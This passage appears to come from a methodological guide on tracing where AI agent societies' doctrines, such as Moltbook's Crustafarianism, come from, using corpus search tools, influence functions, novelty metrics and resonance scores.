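Mixing models with different priors makes it less likely that agreement comes from a shared prior. Take the earlier model that picks the lobster with probability 0.6 and each of four other animals with probability 0.1, so that isolated copies match 40% of the time. Call it X, and suppose model Y favours the heron just as strongly. An isolated X and Y then match only

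0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 15%

of the time. If agents in a mixed society agree just as often across models as within them, and well above these rates, contact probably produced the agreement. If the X agents worship lobsters and the Y agents worship herons, there may be two priors and no common culture.

In Ko and Geiping's mixed debates, different models partly converged. Their final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model debated itself, ranging from −1.3% to 68.0% across 17 pairs. The researchers also measured how far each model moved towards its partner's usual endpoint, where 0 means no movement and 1 means all the way. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku 0.266. Some of this movement may be a statistical artefact, because if a model's debate with itself happened to end unusually far from the partner, its next debate would probably end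 closer whoever took part.

Different models can also develop a shared fiction. In a conversation from *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, Grok and Claude Sonnet invented a colour called "synchroil", wrote a covenant in its honour and performed a "rite of encoding". This looks more like a small religion than anything in the naming games does, but it is only one conversation, and both models already tended to use mystical language when talking to copies of themselves.

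In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied whose convention prevails. Each naming game had 24 agents, with eight each on a large, a medium and a small model from the same family. The researchers gave each model a meaningless five-letter label and filled its agents' memories with it. A speaker then said one label to a listener, replacing the oldest of the 20 labels in the listener's memory, and this repeated with new random pairs. The researchers didn't offer a reward or ask for agreement in the prompt.

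In all seven families, groups most often adopted the strongest model's label, followed by the medium model's and then the small model's. With Gemma 4, groups adopted the largest model's label in 78% of 108 games, compared with 33% expected by chance. Groups that mixed three similarly sized models from different families adopted the three models' labels in 39%, 36% and 25% of games, which is close to chance.

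To explain this, Minegishi and colleagues give each label a strength, w, that depends on the model that introduced it. If x is the share of label A in a group with two labels, their equation becomes

dx/dτ = x(1 − x)[w_A x − w_B(1 − x)],

where τ is time. Label A therefore gains ground when its share is above w_B / (w_A + w_B). They estimated strengths of 3.44 for the largest Gemma model and 2.52 for the smallest, so the largest model's label should tend to win from any share above 42%. The researchers think stronger models repeat the majority of their memory more consistently, and so abandon their own label less easily. That is plausible, but they estimated the strengths from the same games, and the equation attaches the strength to a label even when another model's agent says it.

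These results make mixed populations harder to interpret. Agreement between different models is good evidence of contact, but the content may still come from one model's prior if that model is stronger than the rest. If a mixed society adopts a lobster church, an investigator should therefore rerun it with the strong model favouring herons instead. If the society then worships herons, the god came from the strong model's prior and spread through contact.

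## Searching training text for precedents

If a society's god came from one model's prior, the idea probably came from that model's training text. An investigator who can search that text can look for precedents, which are earlier passages that contain the same or a similar doctrine, slogan or institution. A slogan can express an old idea in new words, so it helps to search at four levels with different tools.

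| Level | Example from Crustafarianism | Way of searching |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | "the shell is mutable" | string search |
| Paraphrase | a being should change its form in order to grow | embedding search, combinations of keywords |
| Narrative template | an old self dies and the new one gathers disciples | keywords to find candidates, then reading |
| Institutional form | a founder, prophets, tenets, a scripture | a written checklist, applied to known religions and fiction |

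Before the first query, the investigator should write down the search terms and what will count as a match at each level.

### Counting strings with infini-gram

The search engine Infini-gram sorts the corpus in advance, because reading trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) explain in *Infini-gram* how it counts n-grams (sequences of n consecutive tokens) of any length.

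The index is a suffix array. A suffix is everything from one position to the end of the text. Take the eight-word corpus "we shed the shell and shed the skin" and sort its suffixes alphabetically:

| Rank | First word's position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | and shed the skin |
| 2 | 2 | shed the shell and shed the skin |
| 3 | 6 | shed the skin |
| 4 | 4 | shell and shed the skin |
| 5 | 8 | skin |
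| 6 | 3 | the shell and shed the skin |
| 7 | 7 | the skin |
| 8 | 1 | we shed the shell and shed the skin |

The suffixes that begin with "shed the" are next to each other, at ranks 2 and 3, so the engine only has to find the first and last to get the count, 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. Each comparison halves the remaining search range, so finding either end takes about 42 comparisons in a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens.

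The array stores only the positions (5, 2, 6, 4, 8, 3, 7, 1). The array and the text together take 7 bytes per token, or about 10 terabytes for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. A table of every five-token sequence in that corpus would take 28 terabytes and still couldn't be used to count longer strings. Infini-gram returns a count in under 20 milliseconds on average.

Anyone can query the public version of infini-gram, which is documented in its *API Endpoint*. It matches whole tokens, so a query for "a" counts the word and not the letter, and each form of a word needs its own query. A newer version, infini-gram mini, matches individual characters but is case-sensitive, according to its own *API Endpoint*.

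### Tracing output with OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace starts from a model's output, so the investigator doesn't have to guess which strings to search for. It comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that develops the Olmo models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the output that occur word for word in the training data. A stretch can't run past a full stop.
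2. Multiply together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, and keep the stretches with the lowest products. This favours long stretches and rare words. For an output of L tokens, the software keeps 0.05L stretches, rounded up.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge passages from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by BM25, a score for shared words that gives rare words more weight.

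The average response in the researchers' speed test had 458 tokens, so step 2 would keep only 23 stretches. A sentence without a highlight may therefore have precedents too. The matches vary in relevance, which GPT-4o rated at 1.82 on average for the top document, on a scale from 0 to 3. In one of the better cases, Olmo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool traced "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits.

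To trace a text, OLMoTrace needs the full training data of the model that wrote it. An investigator could run a society on an Olmo model and trace the doctrine it produces. For Crustafarian texts written by another company's model, the tool could only search Olmo's training data for matching strings.

Word-for-word matching works poorly when a few words change. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on programs after renaming variables and other elements. With excerpts of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did, because every new name interrupts the match. A doctrine that replaces "skin" with "shell" in an old saying would be harder to trace for the same reason.

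### Embedding search and influence functions

Embedding search can find a paraphrase that shares no words with the original. The investigator splits the corpus into passages, computes an embedding for each passage and for the tenet, and ranks the passages by cosine similarity,

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a and b are the two lists of numbers. Running an embedding model over a whole training corpus is expensive. A cheaper way is to collect candidates by keyword and embed only those, but this misses passages without the keywords. Somebody also has to read the top results, since Schaeffer and colleagues' comparison of metaphors showed that texts with different ideas can score around 0.7.

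Influence functions address a different problem, which is whether a document affected the model. For a training document z and an output y,

influence = −∇L(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the model's loss on a text, which is low when the model assigns the text a high probability. The gradient ∇L describes how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters, and H describes how the total training loss curves. A negative result means giving z slightly more weight in training would make y more probable.

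Liu and colleagues call this calculation intractable for trillions of tokens, but researchers can run it on a sample. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* describes work by Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty. They sampled about 5.68 million documents, across 576 categories, from the 1.26 billion in Olmo 3's training data and estimated the documents' influence on four benchmarks. Answers to a test of social reasoning drew unusually heavily on literature, customer support and question-and-answer threads, and writing about social life.

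The researchers then made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents. Its score on the social test fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. This is causal evidence, which a text search can't provide. But the sample included only about one in 220 documents, so it would probably miss a single story that had inspired a doctrine. The method is better suited to identifying the kinds of writing that agents draw on when they start a religion.

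### Open and closed corpora

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 selected model releases. It classed 14 as open source or reproducible and the other 27 as open-weight, meaning people can download the model but have little access to its data or training code. All 14 met the audit's requirement for making the data replicable, but none of the 27 did. Most open-weight developers (23 of 27) stated how much text they had used, but only five met the requirement for explaining how they had acquired it.

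An investigator who wants to search a current model's training text has several choices. Ai2 has published the data, code and weights of Olmo 3, and according to a DigitalOcean tutorial, OLMoTrace works with the model. Ai2's paper *Olmo 3* names Stanford's Marin and Swiss AI's Apertus as other fully open models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a more recent version of Apertus with open data. Its developers continued training from Apertus 1.0, so a search has to cover the earlier model's data too. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another open model and its data mixtures for each training stage.

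Infini-gram's public list of model corpora stops at the Olmo 2 generation. For newer models, investigators may have to build the index themselves. Building the index for RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, took about two days on a machine with 128 processors.

The training data of leading commercial models is not public. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), a post by one of infini-gram's creators, says that open datasets give "some proxy" for it. Infini-gram mini can search Common Crawl's monthly copies of the web from January to July 2025, each with more than two billion documents. A hit shows that a text was on the public web by the date of the copy, though the developer may have filtered it out. A miss is weaker evidence, because developers can also train on books, licensed archives and text written by other models.

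Even common phrases vary in frequency between proxies. "University of Washington" occurs about 1.7 times per million tokens in RedPajama and 0.7 times in DCLM, another public corpus, based on counts in the two search engines' documentation. Some of the difference may come from the engines' matching rules.

With a closed model, the investigator can also give it the opening of a suspected source and see whether it continues word for word. If it reproduces a long and distinctive passage, that is strong evidence that it has seen the text, but failure is only weak evidence that it hasn't. Another option is to rerun the society on an open model and, if a similar doctrine appears, look for its source in that model's training text.

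### A search for "the shell is mutable"

There seem to be no published string counts for this Crustafarian tenet, so the queries below come without results.

The first step is to establish the exact wording to search for, because it varies between sources. New Humanist's *Artificial intelligence agents seem to have created their own religion, Crustafarianism* quotes "the shell is mutable", while a recruitment post in Papadopoulos and colleagues' study contains "The shell must be shed". New Humanist also quotes a longer passage by an agent called RenBot, which includes the advice to "shed what's stale, keep what's true". It credits RenBot with founding the religion, although other accounts name Memeothy.

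A precedent must also be older than Moltbook, which launched on January 27, 2026, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). If the model learned the idea in training, the precedent must predate the model's training cutoff too.

**Wording.** The investigator searches for:

- "the shell is mutable", also with a capital T and with every word capitalised;
- "the shell must be shed";
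- "shed what's stale", with both straight and curly apostrophes;
- "Crustafarian" and "crustafarian".

Someone has to read every match to check what the words mean in context. Programmers call a command-line program a shell and call data mutable if a program can change it, so a match for the first string might come from a software manual.

**Moulting as rebirth.** Infini-gram can combine words:

molt OR moult OR shed OR slough AND shell OR skin OR carapace AND reborn OR rebirth OR renewed

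The engine groups ORs before ANDs, and by default requires neighbouring groups to occur within 100 tokens of each other. If a group has more than 50,000 matches, it checks only a random subset of them. According to the documentation, even "birds AND oil" can return zero for this reason. Before concluding from a zero that the text contains no match, the investigator should raise the limit, to as much as 500,000, or drop the most common words.

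The idea is at least as old as the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, in which a snake eats the plant that makes the old young again and then sheds its skin. The query includes "slough" because English translations often use that word for the shedding.

In "Lobsters", the first chapter of Charles Stross's science fiction novel *Accelerando* (2005), the uploaded minds of lobsters ask a man named Manfred Macx to help them escape. Stross made the book free to read online, so a web corpus may well contain it, and searching for "Manfred Macx" near "lobsters" would help find out. The chapter is a precedent for connecting lobsters with machine minds, but not for a religion of moulting. OpenClaw's old lobster theme is a simpler explanation for the agents' lobster, and ForkLog traces the religion's name to a joke in that software's community.

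**Parody religions and religious machines.** The name Crustafarianism has the same ending as Pastafarianism, the parody religion that *Project Sid* planted in Minecraft. Another parody religion, the Church of the SubGenius, can also be compared with the checklist for institutional form. New Humanist points to the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which some of the artificial Cylons believe in one god, more fervently than the humans practice their own religion. *Let There Be Claws* reports a cluster of Moltbook posts with the keywords "robotheism, church, covenant, corrigibility", and "robotheism" is rare enough to search for separately.

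These precedents cover the main ingredients separately, but none of them has a machine religion about moulting lobsters. If the investigator defined the novelty claim as that combination, the search still needs a query such as

lobster OR crab OR crustacean AND robot OR AI OR chatbot AND church OR religion OR prophet

in corpora that end before Moltbook. It should allow for up to 1,000 tokens between groups, because a story may introduce its lobster long before its church.

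### Misleading hits and misses

Short phrases match by chance. When Liu and colleagues tested infini-gram on human-written documents from outside a corpus of 360 billion tokens, they found that the six tokens before any given token typically occurred in the corpus in the same order. A four-word tenet could therefore match text in a large corpus even if the two texts are unconnected.

Duplicates can make one precedent look like many. Infini-gram counts occurrences, so an article that appears on 300 websites can add 300 to the count. The investigator should group hits by original source.

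Some apparent precedents were written after the doctrine, since a web page can have the wrong date or an old article can have new comments. Pages in the July 2025 crawl avoid this problem because they were collected before the doctrine appeared. Later corpora are riskier because they may include Moltbook posts. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) offers a cleaned collection of these posts and studies the effects of training models on it.

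English queries miss precedents in other languages. The largest topic cluster in *Let There Be Claws* consisted of 644 posts in Chinese, and a doctrine from such posts may have Chinese sources. The investigator should translate the queries and have a fluent reader suggest equivalent idioms, since a literal translation of "shed the shell" may not be a phrase people use.

Some descriptions, such as "a religion with an animal god", are so broad that precedents are easy to find. To check for this, researchers can apply the description to a dozen unrelated doctrines. If it fits most of them, it is too broad to show where the agents' doctrine came from.

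### Searching equally hard for a human doctrine

A persistent searcher can find some precedent for almost any doctrine, so the investigator needs to search equally hard for precedents to doctrines that people made and compare the counts. The agents' doctrines and the human ones should get the same number of queries at each level, the same corpora, the same reading time and the same rules for a match. The people judging the matches shouldn't know which doctrines came from agents, so someone else should first remove names and obvious references to software.

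Comparing the agents' doctrines with human ones requires a corpus that contains neither the human doctrines nor articles about them. One option is the Pile, a public corpus from 2020 that infini-gram can search. It can't contain parody religions, manifestos and club rules that people published in 2021, and their authors probably didn't have help from a chatbot. Researchers would search the same corpus for precedents for the agents' doctrines. These may look newer than they are because the Pile lacks recent writing about AI, so the comparison should concentrate on ideas that don't depend on recent technology.

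If the human doctrines have precedents as close as Crustafarianism's, those precedents don't set it apart from ordinary human culture. If the agents' doctrines have closer precedents, especially in wording, replay is more likely. The comparison needs several doctrines of each kind, because a single human example could be unusually original or derivative.

### Why a precedent may not be the cause

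Liu and colleagues warn against treating OLMoTrace's matches as causes of the output. The model may have learned the same idea from another document or combined it from several. The text may also have been in the prompt. For example, a ClawHub add-on contains the Crustafarian tenets and encourages agents to recite them together. An agent that has installed it can repeat "Memory is Sacred" without having learned the phrase in training.

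Papadopoulos and colleagues found that one agent wrote most of the posts about Crustafarianism, and that other agents wrote fewer than ten posts with the installation instruction. The add-on therefore doesn't seem to have spread much through posts, which limits this explanation too. But if one agent wrote most of the material, a search for precedents may only need to cover what that agent or its owner had read.

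To test whether particular documents were the source of a society's doctrine, the investigator has to change the training data. The investigator could make one copy of an open model unlearn the suspected documents and another unlearn an equal number of similar documents about something else, then run the same society on both. A test with less computing could use Olmicro, a set of five small models for which Ai2 is releasing checkpoints from throughout training. Researchers could continue training from one checkpoint with and without the suspected text. Models with at most 2.7 billion parameters may be too weak to sustain a society, but the investigator could measure the probability each version assigns to the doctrine. If removing the suspected text makes no more difference than removing the comparison text, the suspected text probably wasn't the source, or the corpus contains the same idea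 elsewhere.

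## Measuring how new the output is

Tracing a single tenet can take hours of reading, and an agent society writes thousands of texts. To compare whole transcripts, researchers use scores that a program can calculate. The simplest is n-gram novelty, the share of a text's n-grams that don't occur in a reference corpus:

n-gram novelty = n-grams absent from the corpus / all n-grams in the text

### Why long n-grams are almost always new

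The search example used the eight-word corpus "we shed the shell and shed the skin". A new text, "we shed the skin and shed the shell", only swaps the two nouns.

| n | N-grams in the text | Absent from the corpus | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 100% |

At four words the text is entirely new, although its message has hardly changed.

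A larger corpus only raises the length at which most sequences look new. If a writer has ten reasonable choices for each next word, there are 10²⁰ possible 20-word sequences, and a corpus of 4.6 trillion words can contain at most about one in 22 million of them. Nearly every 20-word sequence that isn't a quotation or a stock phrase will be absent, whether a person or an agent wrote it. A report that 95% of a society's ten-word sequences are new therefore can't be interpreted until someone scores new human text of the same kind and length against the same corpus.

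McCoy and colleagues (2023) made such comparisons with a set of tests called RAVEN. They found that GPT-2, an early language model, sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words from its training text. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT-2 also had trouble staying coherent where its n-grams were newest. Merrill and colleagues (2024) then built an index called Rusty-DAWG to search larger corpora. Compared with human text, text from the models they tested was less novel for n-grams of more than four tokens and more novel for shorter ones, so a study that reports only one length could find model text either more or less novel than human text.

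### The Creativity Index

The Creativity Index in *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) adds up the share of unique words over a range of sequence lengths, which avoids choosing a single length. A word in the text is unique at length L if none of the sequences of L or more words containing it occur in the corpus. In the swapped text, no word is unique at L = 3, because each belongs to some three-word sequence from the corpus, even though a third of the three-word sequences are new. At L = 4, every word is unique.

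Lu and colleagues gave five models the opening sentence of a novel extract, a poem or a speech and had them continue it. They used RedPajama as the reference corpus. When they counted only exact matches, the human writers' index was 52.2% higher than the models' for novels, 31.1% higher for poems and 115.3% higher for speeches. Telling ChatGPT to be bold or creative made no significant difference.

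When the researchers also counted close paraphrases as matches, the gap for novels grew to 102.5%, so some of the models' apparently new phrases were paraphrases of existing ones. Assistant training lowered the models' index by 30.1% on exact matches but by only 8.9% with paraphrases included, so it seems to narrow wording more than content. A society of chat models could therefore score low on n-gram novelty mainly because its members share a writing style.

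The human texts came from published authors, popular poets and famous speakers, who set a high standard. For an agent forum, ordinary forum posts would be a fairer comparison.

The score also depends on the reference corpus. For human texts older than RedPajama, Lu and colleagues removed documents that copied or quoted them, because a famous passage would otherwise score zero. An investigator scoring Crustafarian tenets would likewise have to remove copies of Moltbook. For GPT-4, the corpus lacked text the model might have copied, since much of its training text was newer than RedPajama or private. The researchers instead compared GPT-4's output with text from three other models, and people scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4. That comparison favours people, because it partly measures how much GPT-4 sounds like other models.

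### Whether experts find the same phrases new

Saakyan and colleagues tested whether n-gram novelty matches what professional writers notice. Twenty-six writers read fiction from the *New Yorker* and passages by two versions of Olmo. They rated whether short expressions made sense by themselves, fitted the passage, and were novel. An expression counted as creative if it met all three criteria. The researchers collected 8,618 ratings, including those from a small follow-up on GPT-5 and Claude 4.1.

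An increase of one standard deviation in the novelty score roughly doubled the odds of a creative rating. Only about 9% of ratings in the most novel quarter were "creative", but this is slightly above average, since writers called only about 7% of all expressions novel. Writers could also be impressed by familiar wording. One picked out "Even when you're here, you're not here", whose words are among the most predictable in the study. GPT-5's description of a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs" was far more novel, but failed the test of fitting its passage.

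In Olmo's text, newer expressions were less likely to fit the passage, while in human text novelty made no difference. An agent society could therefore raise its n-gram novelty by becoming less coherent. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) deals with this by combining the share of unseen n-grams, o, with a model's rating of quality, q:

novelty = 2oq / (o + q)

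A text with o = 0.9 and q = 0.2 scores 0.33 instead of the ordinary average of 0.55, so strange wording cannot make up for nonsense.

The expert writers rarely chose the same expressions as novel, so their judgments are a less stable standard than they may seem. Saakyan and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.78 for novelty, which means that two writers gave the same rating about 89% of the time. But if each writer had called a random 7% of expressions novel, they would still have agreed 87% of the time. A study of agent doctrines should use several judges for each text and compare their agreement with the level expected by chance.

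Model judges are cheaper. GPT-5 scored 41.3 out of 100 at finding the expressions that writers called novel, while random guessing scored 9.6. The score balances missed expressions against false alarms. GPT-5 did much worse at finding expressions that didn't fit, scoring 13.5. In a separate set of 450 comparisons between passages, its count of novel expressions predicted experts' preferences slightly better than the Creativity Index did, but the difference was too small to show that the model is the better judge.

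### Old ideas in new words

All these scores measure wording, so they can miss similarities and differences in meaning. "The shell must be shed" and "let go of your former form" share no n-gram longer than one word but give much the same advice. Conversely, a string search would find many old uses of *isnād*, even though agents on Moltbook had given the word a new use in checking software.

Readers can easily miss an old idea in a research proposal, so it matters whether they are asked to look for a source. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 research documents written by models. The experts judged that 24% of the documents were paraphrases of earlier work or had borrowed significantly from it. Automated plagiarism detectors did poorly at catching such borrowing. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research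 Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), experts rated how novel model-written research plans were, and plans in AI and climate research averaged 4 out of 5. The study did not include direct plagiarism checks, so a high rating may mean only that the expert didn't know the source.

Judges of agent doctrines should therefore search for sources before giving a score, under the same blind conditions as the comparison with human doctrines. Replacing human judges with a model saves money but has weaknesses. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey, describes a study with more than 100 language researchers in which models agreed with expert reviewers less than other people did. A model judge may also have the same prior as the agents. It could rate the themes they use most as ordinary because it would have written them too, or miss a source that the agents can't name either.

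### Distances between meanings on Moltbook

Embeddings can measure distance in meaning across millions of texts. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) applied them to texts by 30,076 regularly active Moltbook agents and by Reddit authors. Distance was measured as one minus the cosine similarity, so identical texts score 0. Two unrelated posts by different Reddit users score about 0.89.

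| Average distance | Moltbook agents | Reddit authors |
|---|---|---|
| Between one author's texts in the same week | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| To the five nearest texts by other authors | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| To the nearest texts in a monthly Reddit sample | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The agents repeated themselves and one another much more than Reddit authors did. In their first four weeks, the distance between an agent's texts also fell by about 0.013 per week. Lai and colleagues call this narrowing "semantic collapse."

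The evidence that agents became more like each other is weaker. The average distance to other agents' texts fell by 0.0024 per week, but only 45% of agents had a downward trend.

Lai and colleagues warn that embedding distance also responds to topic, genre, length and a model's typical phrasing. An agent that discusses investments every day will score low even if each post contains a new argument. Topic probably doesn't fully explain low scores, since *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that human text on matched topics was more diverse in both wording and meaning than models' continuations. But comparing an agent's posts only with other agents' posts from the same week doesn't show whether the content is historically new. A bot that posted recipes from a Victorian cookbook would score as very distinctive on Moltbook, even though the recipes are old.

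Distinctive output may also come from the agent's owner. One owner of an unusually varied agent said in an interview that he had talked with it about books that influenced him. "I gave my agent a library card," he said. Lai's team also surveyed 53 owners. Among those who had changed their agent's set-up, 39% of the owners of more varied agents had most recently changed its model settings, tools or information sources, compared with 6% of the others. The groups were small and owners chose their own changes, so the study can't show that the changes caused the variety. Still, investigators have a reason to check the owner's inputs before crediting a novel text to the society.

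There was no comparison group of isolated agents, so the narrowing could come from reading other agents' writing, from each agent rereading its own notes, or from a fixed persona.

### New compared with what?

A text can be new to an agent society even if it already exists elsewhere. *Quantifying Novelty and Influence, and the Patterns of Paradigm Shifts* (2019) draws a similar distinction for composers, scoring each piece against all earlier music in the collection and, separately, against the composer's own earlier pieces. It found that Muzio Clementi changed his own style more than he departed from other composers' styles.

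Two studies have measured how new an agent society's output is compared with its earlier output. In *TerraLingua*, a Claude model compares each new text with every earlier text in the society and scores it from 0 (redundant) to 5 (highly novel). The first bulletin board scores high and later ones score lower. The researchers average five scores per text, which reduces random variation but not consistent bias in the model. The inert variant of *TerraLingua* is only a partial baseline for these scores, because its agents still exchange messages.

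Li and colleagues counted n-grams of one to five words on Moltbook. An n-gram is "born" on the first day anyone uses it and "dies" after the last. Births made up a large share of the active vocabulary early on, then settled at a lower level, but neither births nor deaths stopped. The researchers interpret this as lasting turnover. However, the early burst is partly due to the counting method, since every n-gram is new on the first day of any archive. Deaths near the end are also uncertain, because a phrase that seems to have died might return after the data stops. A daily newspaper would probably show continuing births and deaths too, so a comparison with human text is needed to tell whether the result is specific to agents.

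### Novelty that lasts

Culture has to pass from one member of a society to another, and none of these scores measures whether anyone took up the new material. A method from the study of parliamentary debate does. *Individuals, Institutions, and Innovation in the Debates of the French Revolution* (Barron, Huang and colleagues, 2017) analysed 44,913 speeches from the Revolution's first parliament. It used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to describe each speech by the share it gave to each of 100 topics.

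To compare two speeches, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a speech gives topic i a share sᵢ and another speech gives it rᵢ, the divergence of the first from the second is

D(s | r) = Σ sᵢ log₂(sᵢ / rᵢ).

The measure is zero if the shares are equal. *Exploration and Exploitation of Victorian Science in Darwin's Reading Notebooks* (2015), which applied it to Darwin's reading, describes it as surprise, meaning how badly a text violates the expectations of a reader who knows only the other text. Three scores for a window of w texts are calculated from it.

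- Novelty is a text's average divergence from the w texts before it.
- Transience is its average divergence from the w texts after it.
- Resonance is novelty minus transience.

Suppose a forum has two topics, software and religion. Two posts each give 90% of their words to software and 10% to religion. The next post reverses these shares. Its divergence from each earlier post is

0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.1) = 2.536 bits.

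In one version of the forum, the next two posts are mostly about religion. In the other, everyone goes back to software.

| | Software/religion in the next two posts | Novelty | Transience | Resonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The novelty lasts | 20/80 | 2.536 | 0.053 | 2.483 |
| The novelty vanishes | 90/10 | 2.536 | 2.536 | 0 |

Both versions contain the same post, so no score that looks only at the post and its precedents could tell them apart.

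In the French parliament, speeches with more novelty tended to have more resonance, which Barron and colleagues call an innovation bias. The radical Robespierre's speeches were high in both. The conservative Abbé Maury's speeches had low novelty but more resonance than their novelty predicted, because he kept others on the existing subject.

That last result is hard to interpret because novelty is part of the formula for resonance. If novelty and transience vary equally and have a correlation of r, the slope of resonance against novelty is 1 − r, which is positive whenever the correlation is less than perfect, even if the speeches are in random order. A useful check is to shuffle the texts many times and see whether the slope is steeper in the original order than in the shuffled ones.

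A proposal can also have low resonance because it succeeded. From late 1790, committees introduced proposals with high novelty and unusually low resonance, and judging by the transcripts, the parliament seems to have often accepted them with little discussion. Agents that agree on a cleaning rota and never mention it again would produce the same pattern.

### Scoring an agent transcript

*Innovation and Word Usage Patterns in Machine Learning* (2023) applied these scores to research papers, but nobody seems to have published them for an agent society. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports a related measure, how quickly Moltbook posts stop attracting comments. Most stop within hours, much as on human social media. But an idea can survive in later posts after the first one stops getting comments.

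An investigator could adapt the method as follows.

1. Remove exact duplicates. Zhang and colleagues found that 51.2% of comments in their Moltbook archive were copies of templates, and one text appeared 10,637 times. Such a script would look like a very persistent idea.
2. Combine short posts by the same agent. The French speeches averaged about 106 words after the researchers had removed very common ones, and a topic model can do little with a ten-word comment.
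3. Fit one topic model to the transcripts from all conditions together, so that a topic means the same thing in each.
4. Order the texts by what agents could read. On a site with tens of thousands of posts a day, seven consecutive posts cover a minute or less and may come from unrelated conversations. The order within a thread or community is more meaningful.
5. Leave an agent's own later texts out of the window. Otherwise, an agent that repeats its persona every day will appear to have influenced the society.
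6. Try several windows. A topic that lasts for the next ten posts may be gone a week later.

The investigator has to apply the same steps to the no-interaction baseline. Suppose twelve isolated agents all start by writing about software and turn to religion around the third day, as their memory files fill up. The investigator merges their texts into one timeline, as if they had shared a forum. The first religious text then has high novelty, and it has low transience because the other agents soon write about religion too. Its resonance could be close to 2.5 bits even though no other agent read it.

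If the first religious text has an average resonance of 1.9 bits in live societies and 1.6 bits in groups of isolated agents, contact between agents accounts for at most about 0.3 bits. A researcher who scored only the live societies would have attributed all 1.9 bits to the founder. Researchers can test whether a particular text mattered by running the society from a saved checkpoint with and without that text.

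A doctrine can have high resonance without being new to the world. The priests in *Project Sid*, for example, could have scored well with Pastafarianism, which existed before the simulation. The investigator still needs the corpus search to check whether a doctrine already existed, and should report that result separately from the resonance score.

Topic shares can also miss a practice that uses familiar words, such as a new way of dividing the work that agents still call "the rota". If the world logs actions, the investigator can use shares of actions instead. If agents put 80% of their spare food in private boxes and 20% in a common store, and one agent reverses these shares for a day, that day has a novelty of 1.2 bits. If the others then copy the agent, that day's transience falls towards zero, even if no agent writes about the change.
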